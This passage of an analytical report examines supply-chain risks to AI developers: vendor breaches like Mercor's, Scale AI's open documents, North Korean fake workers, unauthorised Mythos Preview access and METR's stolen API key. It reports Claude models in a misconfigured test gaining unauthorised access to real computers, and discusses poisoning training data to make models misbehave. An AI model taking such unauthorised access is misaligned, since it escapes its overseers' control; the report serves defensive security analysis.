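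Anthropic's spokesperson said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. If so, the whole effort took longer than the 12 hours in the headline. The detail also makes the case more relevant here, because the attackers got in once they turned to the software of Anthropic's suppliers.

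The two companies disagree about how much this matters. In a draft report, Cathedral called the result a wake-up call for American companies and said weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have an interest in the dispute, since Cathedral sells security tools to companies and government agencies, and Anthropic has customers to reassure.

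Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better, but added that many companies struggle with applications connected to their systems. An Anthropic employee who had resigned publicly the month before had also criticised the company's reliance on conventional business software.

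Anthropic responded much faster than most victims of Cloud Hopper. "We shut off their access the same day," a representative told Chowdhary, adding that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it, and found no sign that anybody else had used the same weaknesses. This good result is only weak evidence of how long a spy would have lasted, because Cathedral intended to report what it found, so it had less need to hide and no need to come back. The monitoring also flagged only some of what the agents did, and an intruder who wanted to stay would try to stick to activity it didn't flag.

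Cathedral says it has told the vendors about the flaws, but it has not named the vendors publicly, for security reasons. Anthropic knows which of its suppliers to watch, while another AI developer that uses the same software will learn of the flaws only if the vendor discloses them.

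## Data-labelling vendors

Data-labelling vendors help make an AI developer's models, whereas outsourcers and hosted services handle its office work. The vendors therefore learn things about the models that few other outsiders know.

### What vendors do and what they learn

A language model first learns from huge amounts of text. Its developer then trains it further on examples that people have written or rated, and buys many of these from vendors. In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, Hovde (2025) puts this spending at roughly $1 billion a year for each leading developer.

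The work can be quite skilled. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, describes a project at Mercor, a San Francisco vendor, on which several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours. On another Mercor project, workers rated conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English.

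A developer that orders this work reveals something about its plans. The grading criteria describe how it wants its model to behave, and a long series of tasks in one subject suggests that it is trying to improve the model in that subject. Hovde adds that successful vendors work closely with their clients during training and often build tools for them, which can give the vendors substantial information about the models. People who score a model's answers during training also see the output of an unreleased model. They normally see only the answers on a web page, which doesn't let them copy the model weights.

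Vendors try to limit what their workers know. Mercor's managers referred to the developer only as "the client", and one worker told 凤凰网 that nobody had explained what the project was for. But everyone on a project has to read its instructions. VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports that a Mercor project called Musen involved thousands of workers. If any one of them recognises the chatbot and talks, a code name no longer hides the client.

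### Early clients and shared vendors

Developers start using vendors early. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained versions of GPT-2 on ratings from workers it had found through the vendor Scale AI. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights that year, so an intruder had no need to steal them. But an intruder who had broken into Scale then and stayed would still have been inside one of OpenAI's suppliers when ChatGPT was released three years later.

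*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, lists the young companies Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab among Mercor's clients, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An intruder at Mercor could try to reach several young developers through one vendor, without having to guess which of them will matter in five years.

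Competing developers use the same vendor because they need the same people. Finding hundreds of doctors or lawyers who can write good training examples takes time, and a vendor that has found them for one developer can offer them to the next. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruiting platform for software engineers, and switched to training data after many AI developers asked it to find experts. It says about 30,000 professionals now work on its platform each week. In the first half of 2026, about 91% of its revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

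Developers also spread their work over several vendors. Palazzolo reports in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that some, including Anthropic, have tried many of these start-ups. This makes a developer less dependent on any one vendor, but gives an intruder more places to look for the developer's instructions.

### The Mercor breach

On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI services. These versions collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. Mercor was using LiteLLM, and according to its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the malware let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March. Mercor's clients were exposed through a supplier of their supplier, as in the second Fireworks intrusion.

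Mercor confirmed the incident about a day after the intrusion ended. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks for security staff, called Mercor the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign. Spokesperson Heidi Hagberg said Mercor was "one of thousands of companies" affected and had moved promptly to contain the problem.

The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, writes that it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data, although security researchers thought TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims, and did not immediately answer Smalley's for *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

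| | What Lapsus$ or people suing Mercor claim | What the press reported | What Mercor confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | About 4 terabytes | Lapsus$ published samples | An intruder downloaded data; no amount given |
| Contractors' data | A 211-gigabyte user database and about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents; over 40,000 people affected | Samples seemed to include two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected |
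| Clients' data | Nothing listed separately | Datasets and details of secret projects may have leaked | Limited impact |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes | No independent check | Not confirmed |

The 4-terabyte figure comes from the attackers, who wanted money and so had a reason to exaggerate. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presented it as Mercor's finding. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), published two days later, correctly treated it as a claim Mercor had not validated. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some real data but do not show how much.

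The numbers of people affected are easier to reconcile, because 40,000 is less than 1% of nearly five million. The plaintiffs' number could be right and still fit Mercor's "very limited subset". But it comes from a lawsuit filed within about a day after Mercor confirmed the breach, long before the company had finished its own review. Another complaint, described by HR Dive, says only that the breach affected more than 100 people.

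Mercor emailed its contractors about an incident in early April and sent the formal notice on 25 June, almost three months after the intrusion. It offered those affected two years of credit monitoring and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the data for fraud. Credit monitoring helps against ordinary criminals but is less useful against a spy who wants names, faces and work histories to impersonate or approach people who train AI models.

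### What the breach may have revealed about clients

The developers were most worried about their training methods. In a notice on its website, Mercor said the effect on customers' data was limited because many customers use their own platforms instead of Mercor's systems, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is plausible, because if a contractor logs in to a developer's website to rate answers, Mercor doesn't need to store the answers or the ratings.

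But "many" does not mean all customers, and project material can also collect elsewhere. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* notes that, according to Mercor's own help pages, projects can use Slack, Airtable and Notion. The samples Lapsus$ published seemed to include Slack data. On a project like the one 凤凰网 described, where the workers shared a Slack channel, they would probably ask questions about the client's instructions in that channel.

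Screenshots could be another source. Mercor requires some contractors to install monitoring software on their computers, and OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary of press reports, lists computer screenshots among the exposed data. If the software captured contractors' screens while they worked on a client's platform, Mercor could have held images of tasks that never officially left the client's systems. There is no public evidence that the intruder took any such images.

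Mercor says it stayed in regular contact with its customers and gave each customer the findings relevant to them. If so, it treated its customers much better than HPE reportedly treated some of its clients.

### Meta, OpenAI and the lawsuits

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated, according to TechRepublic's summary of Wired's reporting. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. The Next Web reports that Google was also thought to be assessing the damage. The same article is inconsistent about Anthropic, saying in its summary that the company was investigating and later that it had not commented publicly.

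The pause could protect only Meta's future tasks, not data the intruder had already copied. Teiss reports that Meta later said it had ended its work with Mercor after a security review.

Lisa Gill, a Hawaii resident, sued Mercor in federal court in California on 1 April. By late April there were at least seven proposed class actions. *Mercor Data Breach*, by the law firm Hausfeld, describes a complaint that repeats the attackers' figures from public reports, so the complaint does not independently confirm them.

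Some of the lawsuits go beyond the breach and allege that Mercor monitored contractors, shared their data with clients and used recordings of their interviews to train AI without properly telling them. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law. The allegations matter to developers as well as workers, because when a vendor collects more data than it needs, intruders can steal more.

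The breach seems to have done Mercor little commercial harm. 茄子 reports revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by November Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year before. Other vendors may conclude that they could survive a breach too, which would weaken one of their main reasons to spend more on security.

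Mercor says it detected and blocked the intruder quickly, but some other victims of the LiteLLM attack were still exposed in August. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the attackers had collected credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, and that the researcher Kevin Beaumont found some of the credentials still worked almost five months later. The organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

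### Documents that anyone could open

A vendor can also expose its clients without a break-in. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI was keeping project documents for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters read thousands of pages in 85 documents. Some were instruction manuals that Google had marked confidential. Others described xAI's projects or listed contractors' private email addresses alongside comments on their work.

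The likely reason was convenience. A vendor that adds and removes thousands of temporary workers can send them all one link instead of managing access for each person. The link keeps working for people who have left, and for anyone they forward it to.

Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents, which was arguably worse, because a stranger could have changed the instructions on which answers workers should reward. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems. There is no public evidence that a spy read or changed any of the documents, but a careful spy would have had little reason to leave a trace.

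### Vendors with competing interests

In the same month, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale. Google, OpenAI and xAI had all been major customers, and a competitor now owned almost half of the company that handled their training data. Hovde writes that many in the industry saw the deal as close to a takeover, and that some customers began to doubt Scale's neutrality and look for alternatives. Reuters reported that Google, which had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, intended to leave.

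The developers could not easily check whether Scale was passing secrets to Meta, and the risk was enough for some of them to go elsewhere without proof.

Mercor was one of the alternatives to Scale. Its annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025, a period that includes Meta's investment in Scale. Some of this growth probably came from Scale's former customers. If so, the developers left one shared vendor because of a conflict of interest and moved to another, where the March 2026 intruder could reach data connected with several of them.

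*Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Куликова's Russian summary of reporting by Forbes, describes a public dispute in December 2026 over Mercor's sales of training data to Chinese customers. Founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale, criticised the sales. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that the company has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue. He rejected the accusation that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

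If Foody's figure and Forbes' estimate are both roughly right, Mercor is a small part of this trade. Mercor expected its revenue to reach a yearly rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, and 1% of that is $28 million. Forbes put the spending of the six largest Chinese AI developers with American labelling firms at about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). But Mercor's share may grow. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports, citing two people who know of the plan, that the company intends to open an office in Asia next year and is seeking more customers there, including Chinese model developers.

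The critics' concern is reasonable, although they compete with Mercor and have an interest in making it look untrustworthy. A vendor that has spent years learning how one developer grades legal or medical answers can hardly avoid using that knowledge when it writes criteria for another. It could therefore sell some of what it learned from its clients even if it kept their files strictly separate. No public evidence shows that Mercor has given Chinese customers anything that belonged to an American customer.

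An investor could also gain access to a vendor legally. Hovde warns that foreign competitors could buy stakes in American labelling companies to acquire datasets or developers' trade secrets, and recommends that the US government require such investors to notify it. With the right contract, a shareholder might be able to get information by requesting a report, whereas APT10 had to break into HPE.

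### How a vendor differs from a managed service provider

Like HPE, a large labelling vendor serves many clients, so an intruder who gets in can learn about several of them at once. The main difference is that a labelling vendor mostly has information about its clients and, unlike HPE, seldom has administrator accounts on their machines.

This puts the model weights further out of reach, because an intruder who has broken into a labelling vendor still needs a way into the developer. Stolen information can help them find one, and people reportedly used data from the Mercor breach to locate Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not generally available. But the extra step gives the developer another chance to stop the intruder.

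The developer has less chance of noticing the original theft. The Australian company could have found PlugX on its own server. An intruder who copies grading criteria from a vendor's files leaves no trace on the developer's machines or in its logs.

Like Fireworks, a labelling vendor is easier to cut off than a provider that runs the client's computers. But cutting off the vendor cannot undo the theft of information, and a developer whose grading criteria have been stolen can only wait for them to go out of date. Instructions for one model may lose most of their value when its successor appears, while a good method for training models to reason could stay useful for longer.

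Developers can reduce what a vendor stores by having its workers use the developer's own platform, as many of Mercor's clients do. The developer then controls the logs and can close an account when a project ends. But it also lets thousands of people it has never met log in to one of its systems. Their accounts should open only a list of tasks, so a stolen account should give an attacker little access, though a flaw in the platform could give them much more.

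A vendor can also influence a client in a way that administrator accounts do not allow, because the developer trains its model on what the vendor delivers. Somebody could poison this data by adding false or harmful examples to make the model misbehave. Hovde discusses data poisoning mainly as a risk from vendors under a foreign competitor's control, but an intruder at an honest vendor could try the same thing. At Mercor, other workers review the examples before the client gets them. Their review would probably catch crude changes but might miss subtle ones, especially if the intruder had also altered the reviewers' instructions.

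Long-term access to a labelling vendor is also less certain to stay useful to a spy than long-term access to an IT outsourcer. Large companies rarely change the firm that runs their computers, since moving thousands of machines and accounts is slow and risky. Labelling work can end or move to another vendor much faster. One Mercor project stopped two days after a worker had joined it, and Scale began losing major customers within days of Meta's investment. An intruder who had chosen Scale in 2019 to watch OpenAI would have been well placed for about six years, and then would have had to start again at another vendor.

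## Recruiting platforms, individual contractors and outside testers

APT10 got into its targets with stolen passwords. An intruder who goes through an AI developer's recruiting platforms, contractors or testers may not need to steal a password, because the developer or one of its vendors might give them one. A spy could apply for a job under a false name or bribe someone who already has the job.

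### What a recruiting platform holds

Companies use recruiting platforms to advertise jobs, collect applications and interview candidates. The platforms therefore hold applicants' names, contact details and work histories, and often interview recordings and copies of identity documents. They also record where each person has applied, which an applicant's current employer normally doesn't know.

These records could save a lot of work for an intelligence service seeking a source inside an AI developer. Work histories show who has trained large models or run the computers that store their weights. Applications show which of these people want to leave their jobs. Somebody posing as a recruiter could then approach one of them with a suitable offer, and the target would have a reason not to mention it to colleagues. Recordings and identity documents would be more useful for impersonation, such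 as phoning the help desk as an employee to get a new password.

Old applications keep much of their value to an intruder. Someone who applied for a junior post in 2020 may run a team by 2026, and a work history, unlike a password, can't be changed. An intruder who stayed inside a platform for years would also see who applied first to developers that were still little known.

This is inference, since there seems to be no public case of an intelligence service using a commercial recruiting platform's records to approach AI researchers. The closest precedent is a breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which disclosed in 2015 that intruders, whom American officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Those records were probably more useful to a spy than job applications would be, because they included details such as debts and relatives abroad,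 which applications usually leave out.

### The Paradox.ai exposure

In the summer of 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a website that many McDonald's franchisees use to screen job applicants. Paradox.ai supplies its chatbot, Olivia. Futurism reports that the researchers logged in with "123456" as both username and password and found they had administrator access to a test restaurant.

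The University of Hong Kong's *McDonald's 'McHire' Job Application exposed more than 64 million records* (2025) quotes Paradox.ai as blaming an old password on the test account and a separate flaw in the API. The flaw let the researchers go from a test restaurant, which had no real applicants, to real people's chats with Olivia.

The figure of 64 million refers to accessible records, which included names, email addresses and phone numbers, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Paradox.ai said the researchers had viewed the details of five applicants and that nobody else had used the account. The number of people at risk was probably below 64 million, because anyone who applied twice may have had two records.

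Paradox.ai called this an isolated incident that had not affected its other customers. Krebs on Security questioned this, citing recent security breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam. A client would worry more about an intruder with an employee's password than about two researchers who reported what they had found, because the intruder could come back.

A platform that screens engineers could make the same mistakes as the one that handled McDonald's job applications, and it would interest spies looking for model weights far more. Its clients would have no way of seeing that a forgotten test account had "123456" as its password.

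### Workers under false names

North Korea sends IT workers to take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's identities. The schemes depend on helpers in the United States. A helper provides an identity, either their own or a stolen one, which the worker uses to apply. The company then mails a laptop to the helper's home. The helper connects it so the worker can control it from abroad, and passes on most of the wages. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced that two helpers in a Georgia case had also taken drug tests for the workers.

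The employer sees its own laptop connect from an American home during working hours, with the right password. A client of HPE saw a similarly legitimate-looking connection when APT10 logged in as an engineer.

| Announced | Defendants | US companies affected | Illicit revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Christina Chapman, sentenced to 8.5 years | more than 300 | more than $17 million |
| November 2025 | Five people who pleaded guilty | more than 136 | more than $2.2 million |
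| April 2026 | Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, sentenced to 9 years and 7 years 8 months | more than 100 | more than $5 million |
| May 2026 | Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, sentenced to 18 months each | nearly 70 | more than $1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would give too high a total. Prince was one of the five who pleaded guilty in November, and the scheme he took part in accounts for at least 64 of the companies in the May figure.

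Prince also ran a staffing company, Taggcar, which supplied supposedly "certified" workers to its clients from June 2020 to August 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. Companies that hire through a staffing firm often rely on it to check workers' identities, which doesn't protect them if the firm is part of the fraud.

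The usual motive is wages. North Korea uses the money to pay for its weapons programmes, and US officials say one worker can earn up to $300,000 a year. Fortune (2025) puts the total at up to $600 million a year. Espionage is found less often, although the FBI has warned that some workers copied their employers' data or used it for extortion.

The clearest exception is also the case that comes closest to involving an AI company. Between January and April 2024, an overseas member of the Wangs' scheme accessed the laptop and files of a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The stolen files included technical data under US arms export controls, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The announcement does not explain who wanted the data or what happened to it. The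 announcements of November, April and May do not name any developer of leading AI models among the employers.

Prosecutors may also be more likely to find wage fraud than espionage, because wages leave bank records, while a worker who copies a file they are allowed to open may leave no unusual trace. North Korea could also place a worker for the money and later order them to copy something. Until then, the worker has a good reason to do the job competently and avoid attention in order to keep the wage, just as a spy would in order to keep standing access.

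AI has made these jobs easier to get and keep. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to prepare for interviews and then to do the work. This is evidence that they used an AI developer's product, not that they gained access to the developer itself.

Getting hired by one of Anthropic's vendors might have been easier than getting hired by Anthropic. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms on which Anthropic collects human feedback, and the vendors vetted them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The article summarises a risk report, published on 14 August 2026, in which Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 somebody planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance testing models for dangerous behaviour.

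Anthropic was concerned about biological weapons because the models on these platforms had run for eleven months without the filters that normally block help with such weapons. It used a model to search all the messages people had sent, and staff read 62 of the most worrying conversations along with a sample from authorised tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The search covered only what people had typed, so it could not show whether they were who they said they were, and it could have missed a spy who spent those months doing ordinary rating work.

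### The Mythos Preview access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to its launch partners and around 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software first. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum were using the model the day it was announced, and were still using it regularly when the article came out two weeks later.

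One member of the group reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor and had credentials for that work. The group still had to find the model, and did so by guessing its web address. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, writes that the group guessed using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) mentions only that the group knew how Anthropic usually writes such addresses. Both accounts can be true, since the group may have learned this from the stolen data.

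The guess worked only because the guesser had the contractor's credentials and those credentials opened models the contractor didn't need for assigned work.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment. This suggests that Anthropic's other systems were safe, but it is not reassuring about Mythos Preview, which the group could use without entering the core systems. The group's members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use the model for cyberattacks.

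Nobody has reported that the users copied the model weights, which stay on the developer's servers when people use a model this way. Once the developer cuts off access, the users have only the answers they saved.

Anthropic's August report probably describes the same case, although The Next Web does not connect the two. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. They used Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, which fits the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's article. According to the report, nobody took model weights or customer data. The match is not certain, because press accounts mention a guessed address rather than a stolen key.

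Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic found out from an outsider. As with Cathedral's test, the quick response is weak evidence of how a spy would have fared, because a spy would not have demonstrated the model to a journalist and might have kept the access until the contract ended or somebody fixed the flaw.

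David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. That seems reasonable. He also said that China must already have breached the model, but there is no public evidence of this.

### A tester's stolen key

AI developers also let outside organisations test their models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models can carry out long tasks by themselves. According to its website, it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An intruder in METR's systems, like one in a large labelling vendor's, could therefore see information about several competitors at once.

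METR had considered this risk. According to a February 2026 description of its safeguards, it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers who test a model see its answers (METR, 2026). Staff can log in to most services only from approved devices. METR also warns them not to put sensitive information in the names of calendar events, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms. Concern about the same weakness led the investigators of Cloud Hopper to plant false entries in their clients' calendars.

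A month later, an attacker stole one of METR's API keys from a computer that these measures did not cover. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, with a control page that was supposed to require a login. The researcher had used AI to write the program, and a fault in it silently disabled the login, leaving the page open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the page, asked one of the agents for its key and got it. The attacker also set up a way to return to the server. METR (2026) disclosed the incident on 31 August.

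Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to run up about $600,000 worth of model use. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use models heavily and produce many odd error messages. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to check and no spending limit. APT10 similarly hid among a provider's logins, although this attacker seems to have had no interest in METR's secrets.

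The key worked only for publicly available models, and the researcher had no access to unreleased ones. METR believes the attacker saw nothing sensitive. METR keeps sensitive work separate from the rest, which limited the damage even though the researcher had taken the key outside its systems.

METR came closer to a serious loss in May 2026. Someone warned it that hackers, apparently after money, might be trying to use it to reach advanced models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent phishing emails to staff and used AI agents to look for weaknesses. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left a database of unpublished test results open to public queries. The database was supposed to cover only public models but also contained some data from sensitive ones. The hackers tried this route in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered how to exploit it.

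METR switched off nearly all its public services when it received the warning. A few days later, still unaware of the fault, it put the vulnerable service back online. An independent researcher eventually reported the fault. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems and hired a security lead. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) notes that nobody has attributed either incident to a known group.

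A tester's mistakes can also give a model access to systems outside the test. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards for a test, had gained unauthorised access to real computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces this to an error in the set-up of an outside organisation's test environment, which had left the models connected to the internet. There is no suggestion that an intruder was involved, but one who controlled such an environment could have connected the models to the internet deliberately.

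### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They work in its offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information and decides what counts as sensitive. The company compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee.

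Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wanted outsiders to see so much. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions, but some of the evidence would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can read that evidence in private and tell the public their conclusions.

The benefit was visible within three weeks. Anthropic's August risk report covered the danger of AI that speeds up AI research, and METR checked that section against a private version of the report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the published report would have had much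 less basis for disagreeing.

A second METR publication from the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. People at METR therefore know things that Anthropic considers too valuable to publish. They would be obvious targets for a foreign intelligence service, and the number of METR staff with this access is public.

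The working arrangements reduce the risk. Anthropic can monitor its own laptops and close six accounts in minutes, whereas a developer cannot see a key stored on a tester's server. An intruder who broke into METR's network would not automatically get into Anthropic's, unless staff had copied material across or reused passwords. It is harder to protect what the six people remember, but that is equally true of every employee who leaves for a competitor.

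Giving six more people staff-like access adds little to the exposure of a company that let about 50,000 contractors use its feedback platforms, even though each of the six can see far more than a contractor. The added risk looks worth taking for now, because their access gives the public a check on claims it would otherwise have to take on trust.

The risk could grow if the arrangement spreads. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It plans to propose ways for governments to support evaluators who work inside developers by 15 December 2026. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so several developers may let in the same ones. An intruder at one of those organisations could then learn whom to approach for secrets at every developer it evaluates.

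## How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Cloud Hopper matters to AI developers because access gained through a supplier can last for years. A developer hires its first suppliers when it is small and has few security staff, so an intruder who gets in through one of them may still be there when the developer trains a model worth stealing.

Each step is plausible alone, but the conclusion follows only if all of them hold for the same supplier. A recruiting platform that a developer joined in its first month doesn't help an intruder much if the platform has no connection to the developer's network. An early break-in at an outsourcer is useless later if the outsourcer finds it within weeks.

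### Who has made the argument

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights or help somebody steal them. Three go through a developer's suppliers: the services and equipment it uses, outside code in its software, and vendors with access to its information. One example the report gives of such a vendor is a firm that handles alerts about data leaving the developer's network. An intruder in that firm's systems might be able to see the alerts triggered by their theft.

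RAND also describes five levels of security, from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which might stop the most important operations of the most capable states. Its staffing figures support the claim that young AI companies are lightly guarded. At level 1, the security team may be one person. Level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, requires at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more. To meet that requirement, a start-up with 100 employees would need almost a quarter of them on security.

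RAND's level 1 includes a check on the reputation of important software, but a security review of suppliers comes only at level 2. A young developer could therefore do everything listed for level 1 and still sign contracts with suppliers whose security nobody has reviewed. At level 3, any supplier that could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer, and no outside service may have access to the weights. Level 4 is the first level designed to stop a state group like APT10.

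RAND states that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. The study it cites is about undiscovered software flaws rather than intrusions, so the claim has less support than it seems to.

RAND comes closest to the argument about timing when it discusses spies who apply for jobs. A state can train agents long before it chooses which employer to target, because many employers look for the same qualities in applicants. Similarly, a state could compromise a supplier before choosing which developer to target, because competing developers often hire the same few firms.

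*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the know-how behind AI models. It warns that an intelligence service could set up a front company as a supplier or contractor and use it to gain access over time. It also says that some defences, such as buying equipment for different teams through separate channels, need sustained investment well before anybody depends on them.

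Both reports recommend that developers start early, mainly because strong defences take years to build. This reason is separate from the possibility that an intruder is already inside, and it would hold even if no supplier had ever been hacked.

### Which suppliers resemble a managed service provider

The table compares the main kinds of supplier. The client numbers and lengths of engagement are rough, since most contracts are private.

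| Supplier | What it holds | Clients it serves | Usual engagement | What a client can see of an intruder there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service provider or IT outsourcer | Administrator accounts on the client's machines | Often hundreds | Many years | Logins that look like the provider's own work |
| Outsourced help desk | The power to reset staff passwords | Several to hundreds | Years | Password resets, if the client checks them |
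| Hosted software | The client's data, and sometimes keys to its systems | Often thousands | Months to years | Use of the keys, but nothing inside the service |
| Data-labelling vendor | Instructions, grading criteria and some model answers | Several competing developers | Weeks to years, by project | Logins to the client's own platform, but nothing on the vendor's |
| Recruiting platform | Applicants' records | Often thousands | Years | Almost nothing |
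| Individual contractor | One account, with whatever it opens | One or a few | Months to years | Activity on the client's systems, but not always who is behind it |
| Outside tester | Access to models, sometimes before release | Several competing developers | Repeated short tests | Use of the tester's keys, but not the tester's computers |

The comparison is closest for an IT outsourcer, since a developer that gives one administrator accounts is in Ericsson's position.

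Hosted software comes next, because a provider can have many clients and hold keys that work on their systems. Labelling vendors and testers have far fewer clients than HPE had, but nearly all of those clients are AI developers, so an intruder would have much less sorting to do to find them.

The last column is where the suppliers differ least, since a client can rarely examine a supplier's own computers.

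### A worked example

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much an early start helps an intruder. Let x(t) be the chance that an intruder is inside a given supplier at the end of year t. Either the intruder was there a year earlier and kept their access, or they weren't there and broke in during the year. If r is retention, the chance that access survives a year, and p is the yearly chance of a new break-in, then

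x(t) = r·x(t−1) + p·(1 − x(t−1)), with x(0) = 0.

Suppose the yearly chance of a new break-in, p, is 1%, and the chance that existing access lasts another year, r, is 95%. The chance that an intruder has access is then 1% after one year. After two years it is 1.94%, of which 0.95% comes from access that survived and 0.99% from new break-ins. It reaches 2.8% after three years and 7.7% after ten, and keeps rising towards a ceiling of p/(1 − r + p), here about 17%, at which new break-ins balance lost access.

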